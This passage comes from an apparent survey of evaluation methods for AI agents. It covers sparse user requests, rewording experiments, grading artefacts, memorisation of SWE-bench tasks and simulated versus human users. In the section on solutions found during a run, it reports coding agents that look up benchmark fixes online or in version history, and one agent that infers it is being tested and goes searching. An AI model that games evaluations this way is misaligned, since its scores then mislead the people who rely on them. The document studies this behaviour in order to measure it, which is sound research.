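None of these figures measures how much a sparse request lowers the chance of success. A log contains one message for each task, so it doesn't show how the agent would have done with a fuller one. Comparing sparse requests with full ones across a log doesn't solve this, because people may write less when the task is easy. Sparse requests could then succeed more often even if each one would have gone better with more detail.

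For the same reason, the 88% is an average over the tasks that these users happened to have, not the share q_t(m) that the gap formula needs for each task t. People might explain themselves more carefully if they faced the obscure faults in SWE-bench. To find out, researchers would have to give many people the same task and collect what they write.

The logs also lack a reliable measure of success. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. But Entire.io saves a conversation only when the developer commits code, so abandoned sessions can be missing. If these missing sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each rated a zero, the overall average would be 58.6.

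The users are also self-selected. Those in SWE-chat were early adopters of a new tool and were willing to publish their conversations, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own project. Two-thirds of the projects in Tang and colleagues' collection had a single contributor. Such people know their code well and may see no need to explain it. Users also choose which tasks to give an agent, and may hold back those they expect it to get wrong.

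Finally, a short request may rely on context that the agent already has. Tang and colleagues found developers asking the assistant to write plans and requirements into files, then starting a new session with an instruction such as "read architecture.md for context then fully implement". Many projects also keep standing instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of a session. Kim and colleagues left such files out when they measured length.

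*Codified Context* (2026) describes a project in which the agent had extensive documentation loaded in advance. Over 80% of the 2,801 messages in its 283 sessions had 100 words or fewer. The paper presents this as consistent with the idea that loaded context reduces how much users need to explain, but it had no comparison sessions without the documents, and JetBrains users also wrote short messages. Still, a request that looks incomplete in a log may have been complete for the agent that received it. An experiment that cuts a benchmark's request to one line without adding context to the project may therefore give the agent less information than a real user would.

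## Experiments that reword the request and keep the task

Researchers can use the logs to count how often users leave facts out. To measure how much the omissions hurt an agent's performance, they have to give the agent several versions of the same request and keep the code, the tools and the grader unchanged. Kim and colleagues did this in RealSWE with 381 coding tasks.

### Benchmark requests cut down to what users write

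The tasks, drawn from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, cover 192 bugs and 189 new features in 21 projects. The agent received the benchmark's original text in one condition and a shortened request in the other. The shortened request stated the problem and, in about a quarter of the tasks, included additional information such as a link. GPT-5.4 rewrote these shortened requests as casual commands. One, for the web framework Django, was "Add a skip-checks option to the runserver command". Another included a pasted warning and asked for a fix to a glossary error that appeared when two terms differed only in capitalization.

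Seven models attempted each version three times. Each attempt used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness in which the model works only through the command line, and had at most 100 steps. An attempt succeeded if it passed hidden tests.

| Model | Original text | Realistic request | Change, all tasks | Change, bugs | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
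| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

(The changes are in percentage points and come from unrounded rates.)

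Every model did worse on the realistic requests, with drops of 4.0 to 8.0 points and an average of 6.4. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bugs and 3.7 points on features. The models took only about one more step per task, so the extra work made up for little of the missing information.

The 6.4-point gap is between agents' success rates on the original text and on sparse requests, but some users write fuller requests. If agents succeed as often on fuller requests as on the original text, and 88% of requests are sparse, the gap across all requests is 0.88 × 6.4, or 5.6 points. If only half are sparse, which is possible once plans written by language models count as requests, the gap falls to 3.2 points.

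The realistic requests also moved MiMo V2.5 Pro from fourth place to second, past Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Kim and colleagues estimated that MiMo gained 3.7 points relative to Qwen3.7 Plus, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 7.3.

That is weaker evidence of a reversal than it looks. The estimate counts a task as solved if at least two of the three runs passed, while the average success rates in the table give a shift of only 1.5 points. The paper also reports the test for only one of the 21 possible pairs of models, and a pair that stands out because its order changed is more likely to be a product of chance. The two models are only half a point apart on realistic requests, so it is safer to treat them as tied. A tie would still matter to a buyer, because MiMo V2.5 Pro cost 6.5 cents per task and Qwen3.7 Plus cost 16.1 cents.

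### Removing one field at a time

A realistic request differs from the original in both wording and content. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues first gave the DeepSeek and MiMo models a casual version that kept every fact, then removed one field after another. The table shows the average success rate of the four models.

| Type of task | Request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Original text | 56.3% |
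| Bug | All the facts, reworded | 56.3% |
| Bug | Additional information removed | 54.5% |
| Bug | Environment details also removed | 55.1% |
| Bug | Reproduction steps also removed | 54.4% |
| Bug | Desired behaviour also removed | 46.4% |
| Feature | Original text | 44.2% |
| Feature | All the facts, reworded | 42.4% |
| Feature | Additional information removed | 43.0% |
| Feature | Motivation also removed | 39.6% |

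Rewording alone did not change average success on bugs (0.0 points) and lowered it by 1.8 points on features. Some models did slightly better with the reworded requests and others slightly worse, and none of the eight comparisons (four models, two types of task) was statistically significant.

Wording may still have an effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on features, the confidence interval runs from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6. The experiment also tried only one style, a confident, casual command, and left code, error messages and file paths unchanged. It didn't try misspelled requests or requests in Japanese.

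The four models lost an average of 7.2 points across both types of task. In the breakdown from the statistical argument, the text effect accounts for about 0.9 points of this and the information effect for 6.3, so most of the loss comes from missing facts.

On bugs, most of the facts had little effect. Removing the additional information, environment details and reproduction steps together lowered scores by less than 2 points. The only significant change from these removals was that MiMo V2.5 improved when the environment details were removed. This may well be chance, since it was one of twelve comparisons.

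Environment details wouldn't help in this experiment because the agent works inside the environment and can check the software versions itself. The bug reports for 101 of the original candidate tasks lacked these details, so Kim and colleagues copied them from the test environment. Such details may be more useful when a user's program crashes on another machine. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that reproduction steps may be essential for particular bugs, even though they made little difference on average.

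The desired behaviour mattered much more. Removing it lowered success by 8.0 points on average, with significant drops of 7.1 to 8.9 points across all four models. The effect didn't depend on which other fields were present. In ten comparisons with the two DeepSeek models, adding the desired behaviour to different combinations of fields raised success every time, by 6.4 to 10.4 points. Seven of the ten gains were significant after correcting for multiple tests.

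The evidence is less clear for features. Removing the motivation lowered scores by an average of 3.4 points, but DeepSeek V4 Flash lost 7.1 and the other three models lost between 1.8 and 2.8, none of them significantly. The confidence interval for the average effect just excludes zero, while a separate test gives a p-value of 0.076, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The motivation probably helps somewhat, but this experiment doesn't establish that it helps most models.

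Kim and colleagues suggest that rewording lowers scores less on feature requests because these already describe what the user wants. "Add a skip-checks option" states the desired behaviour, whereas a bug report such as "the server crashes" does not.

Agents scored 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when a bug request gave the problem and the desired behaviour than when it gave the problem and additional information. Yet users added additional information about five times as often as they described the desired behaviour.

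### How far the result extends

Kim and colleagues could remove a field only if the original text contained it, so they needed tasks with complete descriptions. Of 1,229 benchmark tasks, 302 had every field and another 101 lacked only the environment details. A quality check removed 22 of these 403, which left 381.

The selected tasks were not unusually easy. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer of them (53.9%) than of the others (63.0%), and the selected tasks had longer reference fixes. But the completeness of the text matters more here than the difficulty. More than a quarter of the benchmark bug reports never stated the desired behaviour, so the agent had no such information to lose on those tasks. The drop across the full benchmarks is therefore probably smaller than 6.4 points.

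Another choice may have made the measured drop too small. Some SWE-bench Pro tasks include a description of the interface, such as function names and inputs. Agents received this description in both conditions, although few users would write it out in a casual request. Removing it would probably lower success further, but some of the new failures would be unfair, since the hidden tests may call functions whose names the agent would have to guess.

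The experiment also left out the strongest models of its time, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which might work out the desired behaviour from the surrounding code more often. The results give little support for this possibility, since the best of the seven models tested lost the most points, and all seven lost a similar share of their original success, between 10% and 16%. But these models cover a limited range, so any extrapolation to stronger ones is uncertain.

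The agents in RealSWE had no user to answer their questions. Most of the loss on bugs comes from one missing field, so an agent that could ask "what should happen instead?" might recover much of it.

### Paraphrases of customer requests and research questions

Outside programming, Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks, τ-bench and GAIA. They used 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. GAIA is a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. They ran every task five times in its original wording. They also had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences.

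The paraphrases were supposed to keep all the information, but some may have added to it. One example question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase begins "hey so the eiffel tower is in france right?" and then asks about Paris. That spares the agent two steps of reasoning, so a test with many such paraphrases would underestimate how much casual wording hurts performance.

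Rabanser and colleagues define prompt robustness as the success rate on paraphrased requests divided by the success rate on the originals, capped at 1. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench, but several models dropped markedly on GAIA. They attribute the difference to how much freedom each benchmark gives the agent. An airline agent has a small set of possible actions, so a slight misreading often still leads to the right one. An agent on the open web may start with a different search and move further from the answer with every step.

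The effect on τ-bench may also be small because the simulated customer writes new messages in every run, so the wording already varies somewhat in the baseline. Paraphrasing gives a sharper contrast on SWE-bench and GAIA, where the original text never changes.

The cap makes the measure hard to interpret when there are few runs. Suppose wording has no effect, so the true ratio is 1. Chance will put some measured ratios above 1 and others below. The cap lowers the high ones to 1 but doesn't change the low ones, so the average is below 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected score is about 1 − 0.4σ.

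For an agent that passes 60% of the time on 26 tasks, with five runs of each version, σ is about 0.1 if the runs are independent. Its expected robustness is then 0.96. An agent that passes only 20% of the time has a σ of about 0.25 and an expected robustness of 0.90. Neither agent is sensitive to wording at all, yet the weaker one appears to be more so. (The error is smaller if an agent tends to pass or fail the same tasks every time.)

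Rabanser and colleagues report that the latest leading models are generally somewhat more robust to rewording, but part of that improvement could come from the cap, because newer models also succeed more often. The cap is less likely to explain the difference between the benchmarks. GAIA has more tasks and therefore less noise, so the cap alone would tend to make it look more robust than τ-bench, but they found it less robust.

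Capping the ratio at 1 also distorts averages across agents. If one agent has a ratio of 0.8 and another 1.2, their average is 1.0 without the cap and 0.9 with it. Averages of the capped scores can't show whether the original wording made benchmark scores too high, because they include losses but not gains.

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) found a larger effect in a much smaller experiment, with 20 invented tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. In one, the agent had to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for a passenger called Bob, and the grader checked that the right flight was booked in his name. Gemini 2.0 Flash passed 96.9% of its runs with the original requests and 88.1% with the most heavily changed ones. GPT-4o fell from 95.0% to 88.8%.

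The heavily changed requests altered the wording and added irrelevant details and corrections, as when a customer asks for one thing and then changes their mind. A lighter version used only synonyms, different date formats and a new order of requirements. According to Gupta, the drop was steepest with the lighter version, which would suggest that wording was a cause.

But Gemini's whole drop is only 14 more failures in 160 runs. Each task accounts for eight of those runs, so two tasks that failed almost every time would be enough to produce the drop. Half the runs also included deliberate tool faults, such as time-outs. The result justifies repeating the test on more tasks and newer models, but it is too weak to count against RealSWE's finding that wording has almost no effect.

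### Whether the grader creates the sensitivity

Some of the largest reported effects of wording may come from how researchers graded the answers. Graders for question-answering tests often look for an exact string, so they can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. Others score the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability, instead of the answer it writes.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. They compared the usual graders with a language model that judged whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the open model Gemma-2 scored between 25% and 90% under the usual grader, depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a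 point. The judge also made the ranking of four open models more stable, raising the average correlation between prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

Stable scores depended on the grader accepting all correct answers, which didn't always require a language model. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the usual grader already recognised equivalent expressions, and its scores were about as stable as the language-model judge's.

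Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity is an artefact of grading. This is convincing for average scores but less so for single questions. When people graded a sample of the answers, the verdict was the same for all 12 versions of the instructions on 73% of the questions, and on only 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The models ran without random sampling, so the change of instructions probably accounts for most of the differences. Gains on some questions cancelled losses on others, so the average barely changed, but a user's choice of version could still affect whether the answer to a particular question was right.

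Grading can't explain every large effect on averages either. In the experiment by Ball and colleagues, GPT-4's success at counting the word "mango" changed by 27 points depending on whether the question or the list came first. The answer was a single number, so a grader was unlikely to misread it.

Hua and colleagues did not test agents. If their explanation carries over to agents, rewording the request should have little effect when the grader checks what the agent did and ignores how the agent describes it. SWE-bench grades this way by running tests on the code, and τ-bench mostly does so by comparing databases.

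Most of the evidence fits this prediction. In RealSWE, which grades solutions with hidden tests, rewording alone had no significant effect. The leading models mostly lost little on τ-bench, while the pronounced drops occurred on GAIA, which accepts only answers that match the expected one apart from minor differences in format. The GAIA drops might occur because a casual question leads an agent to give a casual answer that the grader rejects, rather than because open-ended tasks magnify misreadings. Regrading the GAIA answers by their meaning would help to decide between these explanations. ReliabilityBench is evidence against the prediction, since it checks the final state and still recorded a drop, but its changes went beyond wording.

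Tests of function calling, in which a model must choose the right tool and fill in its inputs, fall between the two kinds of grading. Rabinovich and Anaby-Tavor (2025), in *On the Robustness of Agentic Function Calling*, reworded requests from a standard benchmark and, separately, added tools similar to the correct ones. Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentRobustBench* that performance fell by 13% to 19% under these changes and that many of the errors were mismatched input values. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since a real booking system might accept "NYC" where the grader expects "New York". Others, such as a wrong date, would ruin the booking.

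AgentRobustBench found a smaller effect. Typos, paraphrased requests and reworded tool descriptions lowered accuracy by less than 5% across 21 mostly small models. Misleading tool descriptions lowered it by about 40%, and temporary tool failures by about 30%. The grader applied fixed rules to the tool calls, so rewording can have a small effect even under strict grading.

The 8-point loss comes from missing facts rather than phrasing. For the server that crashes on empty input, a fix could return an empty list or an error message, and hidden tests that expect the error will reject the list. A grader that was better at recognising equivalent answers would reject it too, because the two behaviours aren't equivalent. The tests are arguably too narrow when the request allows either behaviour, but that objection is about which results the grader accepts, not how the request is phrased.

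## Tests for memorised benchmark tasks

In RealSWE, rewording a request without removing any facts had almost no effect on success. The models may still have memorised the tasks, some of which come from SWE-bench Verified, because a model can remember a solution without depending on the exact words of the issue. Researchers need other tests to detect this kind of memorisation.

### How tasks reach the training data

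Companies train language models on large amounts of public code, so a model's training data may include a SWE-bench fix from the pull request, any later version of the project, the release notes or a copy of the benchmark. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites an estimate that 94% of SWE-bench issues are older than the training-data cutoffs of common models. It also cites a search that found 10.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks in the training data of StarCoder, an open model.

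OpenAI recommends that designers put benchmarks behind a password or mark them with canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that let companies filter the files out of training data. Neither measure removes a fix from the project's own code. Most companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour.

### Reproducing the solution from a small cue

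The most direct test is to give a model a task's ID or a line of the issue, without any code, and ask for the fix. OpenAI automated this for SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of each task from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. Because GPT-5 had the maintainers' patch and could have revealed the answer, another model checked the strongest cases for hints.

OpenAI published one example for each model:

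- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a task about Django usernames that could end in a line break. It produced a close version of the issue and the patch, including the new pattern for valid usernames.
- GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence about avoiding a database query when the username is missing. It named the class and method and wrote the two lines that the maintainers had added. They also check for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.
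- Claude Opus 4.5 received a short description of a change to Astropy, an astronomy library. It named the file and the function, and quoted a comment and four lines of code that the maintainers had deleted.

Gemini's answer is the hardest to explain without exposure to the task. GPT-5.2 reproduced the right lines but put them too early in the function, so its patch would have broken logins on sites where people sign in with, say, an email address. Everything Claude quoted was already in Astropy before the fix, so its answer shows detailed knowledge of the project but not necessarily of the patch.

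OpenAI gave no rates, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reported some in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They revealed each issue to the model piece by piece, from general to specific, and human experts judged whether the model added details it hadn't been shown. Every model showed clear evidence of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled parts of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The weaker evidence includes naming an affected file or function, which a model might work out from the issue.

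A comparison with newer tasks helps rule out such guesses. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) deleted the functions that needed fixing and asked models to write them from the issue and the rest of the file. They then counted how many five-token sequences in the result also appeared in the maintainers' code. For Claude 4 Opus, the overlap was 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified but 18.2% on mostly newer issues from the same projects. General familiarity with those projects doesn't easily explain the difference.

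A positive result shows that the model has seen the solution or something close to it, but does not show that the model passed the task because of this. In *NeutronGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents design instruments for neutron experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced one of 16 reference solutions from memory but still failed that task.

A negative result is weak evidence that a task is clean, because a different question might have revealed more. Comparing agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions has a similar limitation. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that the solutions were too different to have been copied word for word, but acknowledges that this doesn't rule out contamination. A model could remember the idea behind a fix and write its own code. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) proposes checking whether a model gives the same solution in separate sessions, since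 solutions that it works out should vary. However, a model would also repeat an obvious one-line fix that it hadn't memorised.

### Naming the file from the issue alone

Another test gives the model the issue but no code or list of files, and asks which file needs changing. Liang and colleagues tried this on ten models. The best, OpenAI's o3, named the right file for 76% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while no model exceeded 53% on other popular projects. The models still did best on SWE-bench Verified when the researchers excluded issues that mention the file.

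Prathifkumar and colleagues found a larger gap with two older models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Given only the issue, the models listed every file in the fix for 63–65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. They did so for only 12% of tasks in BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and for 8–19% of tasks from 2025 in SWE-rebench, which keeps adding new issues.

These figures probably exaggerate the role of memory, because listing every correct file is harder when a fix spans several files. The models named at least one correct file for 71–73% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 43–45% in BeetleBox and 30–39% in SWE-rebench. When Claude 3.5 also received a list of the project's files, it found at least one correct file for 87% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025 and 84% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Not knowing the file names may therefore explain much of its earlier disadvantage on those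 SWE-rebench tasks.

A model can therefore answer correctly because it knows the project or because it remembers the task. Knowing Django's layout is useful to people who work on Django, but it makes the score overstate how well the agent does on a company's private code. If the model names the wrong file, it probably doesn't remember the patch in detail, but it might still recognise the problem and recall the fix once it has found the file by searching.

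### Newer tasks and altered tasks

A model cannot have learned a fix written after its training ended. Researchers can therefore compare its success on tasks from before and after that date, but the newer tasks may also be harder. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 newer tasks from SWE-rebench. Memorisation might account for some of that drop, but the comparison can't show how much. Equal success would be evidence against memorisation only if the two sets were equally difficult.

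Altering the old tasks avoids part of this problem. Chen and colleagues reworded the issue, renamed files and symbols, reordered the code within files, and rewrote the code near the fix. These changes leave the program's behaviour and the bug the same.

| Version of SWE-bench Verified | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Issue reworded | 44.6% | 46.8% | 70.8% |
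| Files and symbols renamed | 37.2% | 40.4% | 66.8% |
| Code reordered within files | 43.0% | 43.4% | 72.0% |
| Code near the fix rewritten | 43.4% | 44.6% | 70.0% |
| All four changes | 36.2% | 35.6% | 66.8% |

Renaming had the largest effect of any single change, 6.0 to 7.4 points. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones to produce the same patch. The new names may have removed a cue that the models had memorised, but they may also have made the code harder to understand. For example, "LedgerSuite" is a less descriptive name for a set of database queries than Django's own "QuerySet".

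To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues made all four changes to the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) both before and after, which suggests that the changes don't in themselves make tasks harder. But a proportional drop as large as the one on SWE-bench Verified would be only four or five tasks, and chance could hide a drop that small.

If an agent's score drops after a task is altered, the agent benefited from whatever the alteration removed, which may be knowledge of the project rather than of the particular fix. An unchanged score shows only that the agent didn't need the removed cue.

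NeutronGym uses a stricter kind of alteration, in which the original solution must fail. For example, it moves a neutron source 15% farther away, so a model that repeats the published design does not pass. Only three of twelve tasks allowed such a change. An equivalent for SWE-bench would have to change both what the program should do and the hidden tests.

### Why OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified

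On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified because of contamination and faulty tests. Contamination raises scores, but most of the test faults OpenAI described lower them.

The audit covered 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). That is 16% of the whole benchmark, though the audit left out 362 tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the maintainers' own solution. One set of tests imported a function, `get_annotation`, that was not named in the issue. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour not requested in the issue. One issue described a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered two others that the maintainers had fixed at the same time.

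Contamination can let a model pass despite such a fault, because a memorised patch includes the missing name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. This is stronger evidence that memorisation affects scores than the answers to OpenAI's probes are, because the model used memorised information while solving the task.

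The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the announcement. If the 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve from the issue alone, an agent with no memory of them could reach at most 83.6%. Further gains near that level might come from better programming or from more exposure to the tasks, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

### What happened to SWE-bench Pro

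OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its creator, Scale AI, had tried to limit contamination by using private code from start-ups and public code with strong copyleft licences, which restrict how others may reuse it. OpenAI's probes found some contamination there too, but it was rarer and milder, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

Later that year, OpenAI and Anthropic themselves reported signs of memorisation. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) recounts that OpenAI added a note about memorisation to GPT-5.5's SWE-bench Pro score in April. Anthropic disclosed that its checks for Claude Opus 4.7 had flagged some problems in SWE-bench Verified, Pro and Multilingual. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores. Such flags are a reason to suspect that a model has been exposed to the problems, but they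 don't show how many points the exposure adds to its score.

In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation because of faulty tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI agents and a researcher identified 27.4% as broken, and software engineers identified 34.1%. Some tests rejected correct solutions and others accepted incomplete ones. These faults could raise or lower scores, but they are not evidence of contamination.

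*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired 391 of the tasks and removed 89. Claude Opus 5 then solved 99.4% of the remaining 642. One result suggests that the models didn't remember all the maintainers' solutions. Among 27 tasks whose instructions were repaired, there were 18 that every agent had failed before the repair. All the leading systems solved 15 of those 18 afterwards. If the models had remembered the solutions, they would probably have passed some of these tasks despite the faulty instructions. But the researchers looked for faults partly among tasks that agents had failed, so this result is weak evidence about the tasks that agents had always passed.

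A score of 99.4% isn't conclusive either. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public fixes are older than the models, and that their precautions cannot remove what a model learned in training. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled V2 tasks would still accept a wrong solution. One was just a table of answers to the 16 queries that the tests used.

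### Solutions found during a run

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain examined 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro for Cursor, which makes a coding assistant. In 63% of the successful runs, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. It usually found the pull request or the corrected file on the web, and sometimes the fix in the project's version history, which the test environment included.

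Jain then removed the history and blocked most internet access. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

The share of copied solutions is much larger than the effect of copying on the score. Copied solutions made up 63 per cent of Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55 points, but the score fell by only 14, so the agent could apparently solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer. Dan and colleagues saw the same pattern when they blocked GitHub for a leading model that had copied solutions from the site on 351 tasks. It still solved 237 of them. Part of the drop may come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

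How often agents search depends on the model and the set-up. When Dan and colleagues left the network open, only 5% of Claude Opus 5's runs contacted a code-hosting site. Jain found that the model made more attempts to find the answer when told to keep working without stopping.

Research agents that answer questions by browsing the web can find leaked answers too. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied six medical benchmarks in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They distinguish search results that only point to the benchmark, pages that contain the question, and pages that also give the answer. For MedMCQA, an older set of exam questions, nearly a quarter of the answers were available online. Leaks raised measured performance by up to 4%. That estimate assumes that questions with and without a leak are equally difficult, which may not be true.

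A log of the agent's actions can show that it looked up the solution, and a second run without access to the solution shows roughly how much this helped. If the log shows no search, the agent didn't look up the solution during that run, but it may still remember it from training.

### Recognising the benchmark

A model may recognise a task as part of a test without remembering the answer. Jain describes an agent working on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing data. The agent tried to reproduce the bug but could not, because the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix. It inferred from this, rather than from the request, that somebody had already solved the problem, and went looking for the solution.

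A model can also recognise a task from its text, as when Gemini 3 Flash described a task from its ID. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) uses two checks for memorisation. The first gives a model the first 60% of a test question and compares its continuation with the rest. The second tests whether the model predicts the question's words better than those of similar baseline questions. A positive result on either check suggests that the model has seen the text. A negative result makes it less likely that the model memorised that specific question, but according to the paper, the model may still have read a lot about AI tests in general.

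### What rewording can and cannot remove

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which deals with exam questions, distinguishes memory of exact wording from memory spread more widely through a model. Paraphrasing counters the first kind, but detecting the second requires new questions. The same is true of coding tasks, because a reworded issue still describes the same bug and needs the same patch.

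Chen and colleagues' results fit this account. Their models showed signs of having memorised most of SWE-bench Verified, yet rewording the issues lowered success by at most 2 points. RealSWE's near-zero effect would therefore be expected whether or not its tasks are uncontaminated.

Contamination may also have led RealSWE to underestimate another effect. Success on bugs fell by 8 points when the request left out the desired behaviour, but a model that has memorised the fix can produce that behaviour without being told what it is. The loss might therefore be larger on tasks the model has never seen, though nobody has tested this directly.

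Memorising the exact text of the benchmark's message raises the chance of success only for that message, p_t(m*), which widens the gap. Memorising the solution can raise p_t(m) for every message about the same task. The gap might then be close to zero even though both success rates are higher than they would be on users' new problems.

New tasks prevent agents from relying on remembered solutions, but they don't make the opening message more realistic. SWE-rebench still gives agents GitHub issues, which tend to include more information than the requests people type. An agent could score lower on it than on SWE-bench Verified because it hasn't memorised the fixes, and the lower score could still overestimate how well the agent would do for users who don't describe the behaviour they want.

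## Experiments that put people in place of the simulated user

τ-bench's simulated customers vary their opening messages, but they may still be easier to serve than real ones. The most direct test is to keep the tasks, the agent and the grader and let people play the customer. Two teams did this and published the results in 2026.

### The same tasks with 451 people and 31 simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each participant read a τ-bench customer's instruction, chatted with an agent built on GPT-5.2, ended the chat when the matter seemed settled, and filled in a survey. Three separate groups each covered all 165 tasks, which gave 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

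The agent passed 63.6% of its runs with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, passing as many as 77.8% of its runs. The human figure comes from 495 conversations and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance doesn't explain the largest gap, which is 14 points, though the typical gap is smaller.

The way Zhou and colleagues chose conversations may have narrowed the gap. They kept only those in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had played the role properly and answered the survey carefully. People who forget half of their instruction are less likely to end up with the database the grader expects, so removing them probably raised the human success rate.

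### How the simulated customers behaved

GPT-4o is a fairly typical simulator, and it wrote very differently from the participants.

| Customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite wording, such as "please" or "thanks" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Uncertainty, such as "maybe" or "I think" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach, such as "instead" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

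Simulators also gave details earlier. On a subset of 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini wrote 43% of its words in its first two messages, compared with 32% for people. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, averaged 4.8 identifying names, numbers or codes per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent failed to find the account and asked again, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. Both customers had supplied the same facts, so the delay came from the terse phrasing or from chance.

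In another task, the agent looked up the wrong flight reservation. The participant just repeated that it was the wrong one, while GPT-4o apologised and suggested something else the agent could do. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators react to trouble too cooperatively, but their counts measure this only roughly, because they searched for certain words in all of the customer's messages, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. For example, a customer who asks at the start for a red suitcase "instead" would count as changing approach.

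Some newer simulators push back more often than people do. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) selected real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator built on GPT-6 Luna continued the same conversations and pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. On a smaller set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 pushed back after 50.0% of challenges, more than twice as often as people.

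The GPT simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. It sometimes disagreed when the assistant endorsed the opinion the simulator was supposed to hold. Huang studied general chat, where people argue about facts more than they would with an airline, so the percentages may not carry over to customer service. Still, it isn't safe to describe every simulator as "too cooperative".

### The User-Sim Index

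To compare simulators, Zhou and colleagues devised the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of six scores:

- communication style, such as length and politeness;
- information pattern, or how much the customer reveals and how early;
- clarification, which covers questions, doubt and certainty;
- reaction to errors, measured by emotion, accusations and changes of approach;
- outcome calibration, or whether the agent succeeds as often as it does with people;
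- evaluation, or whether the simulator rates the agent as people do.

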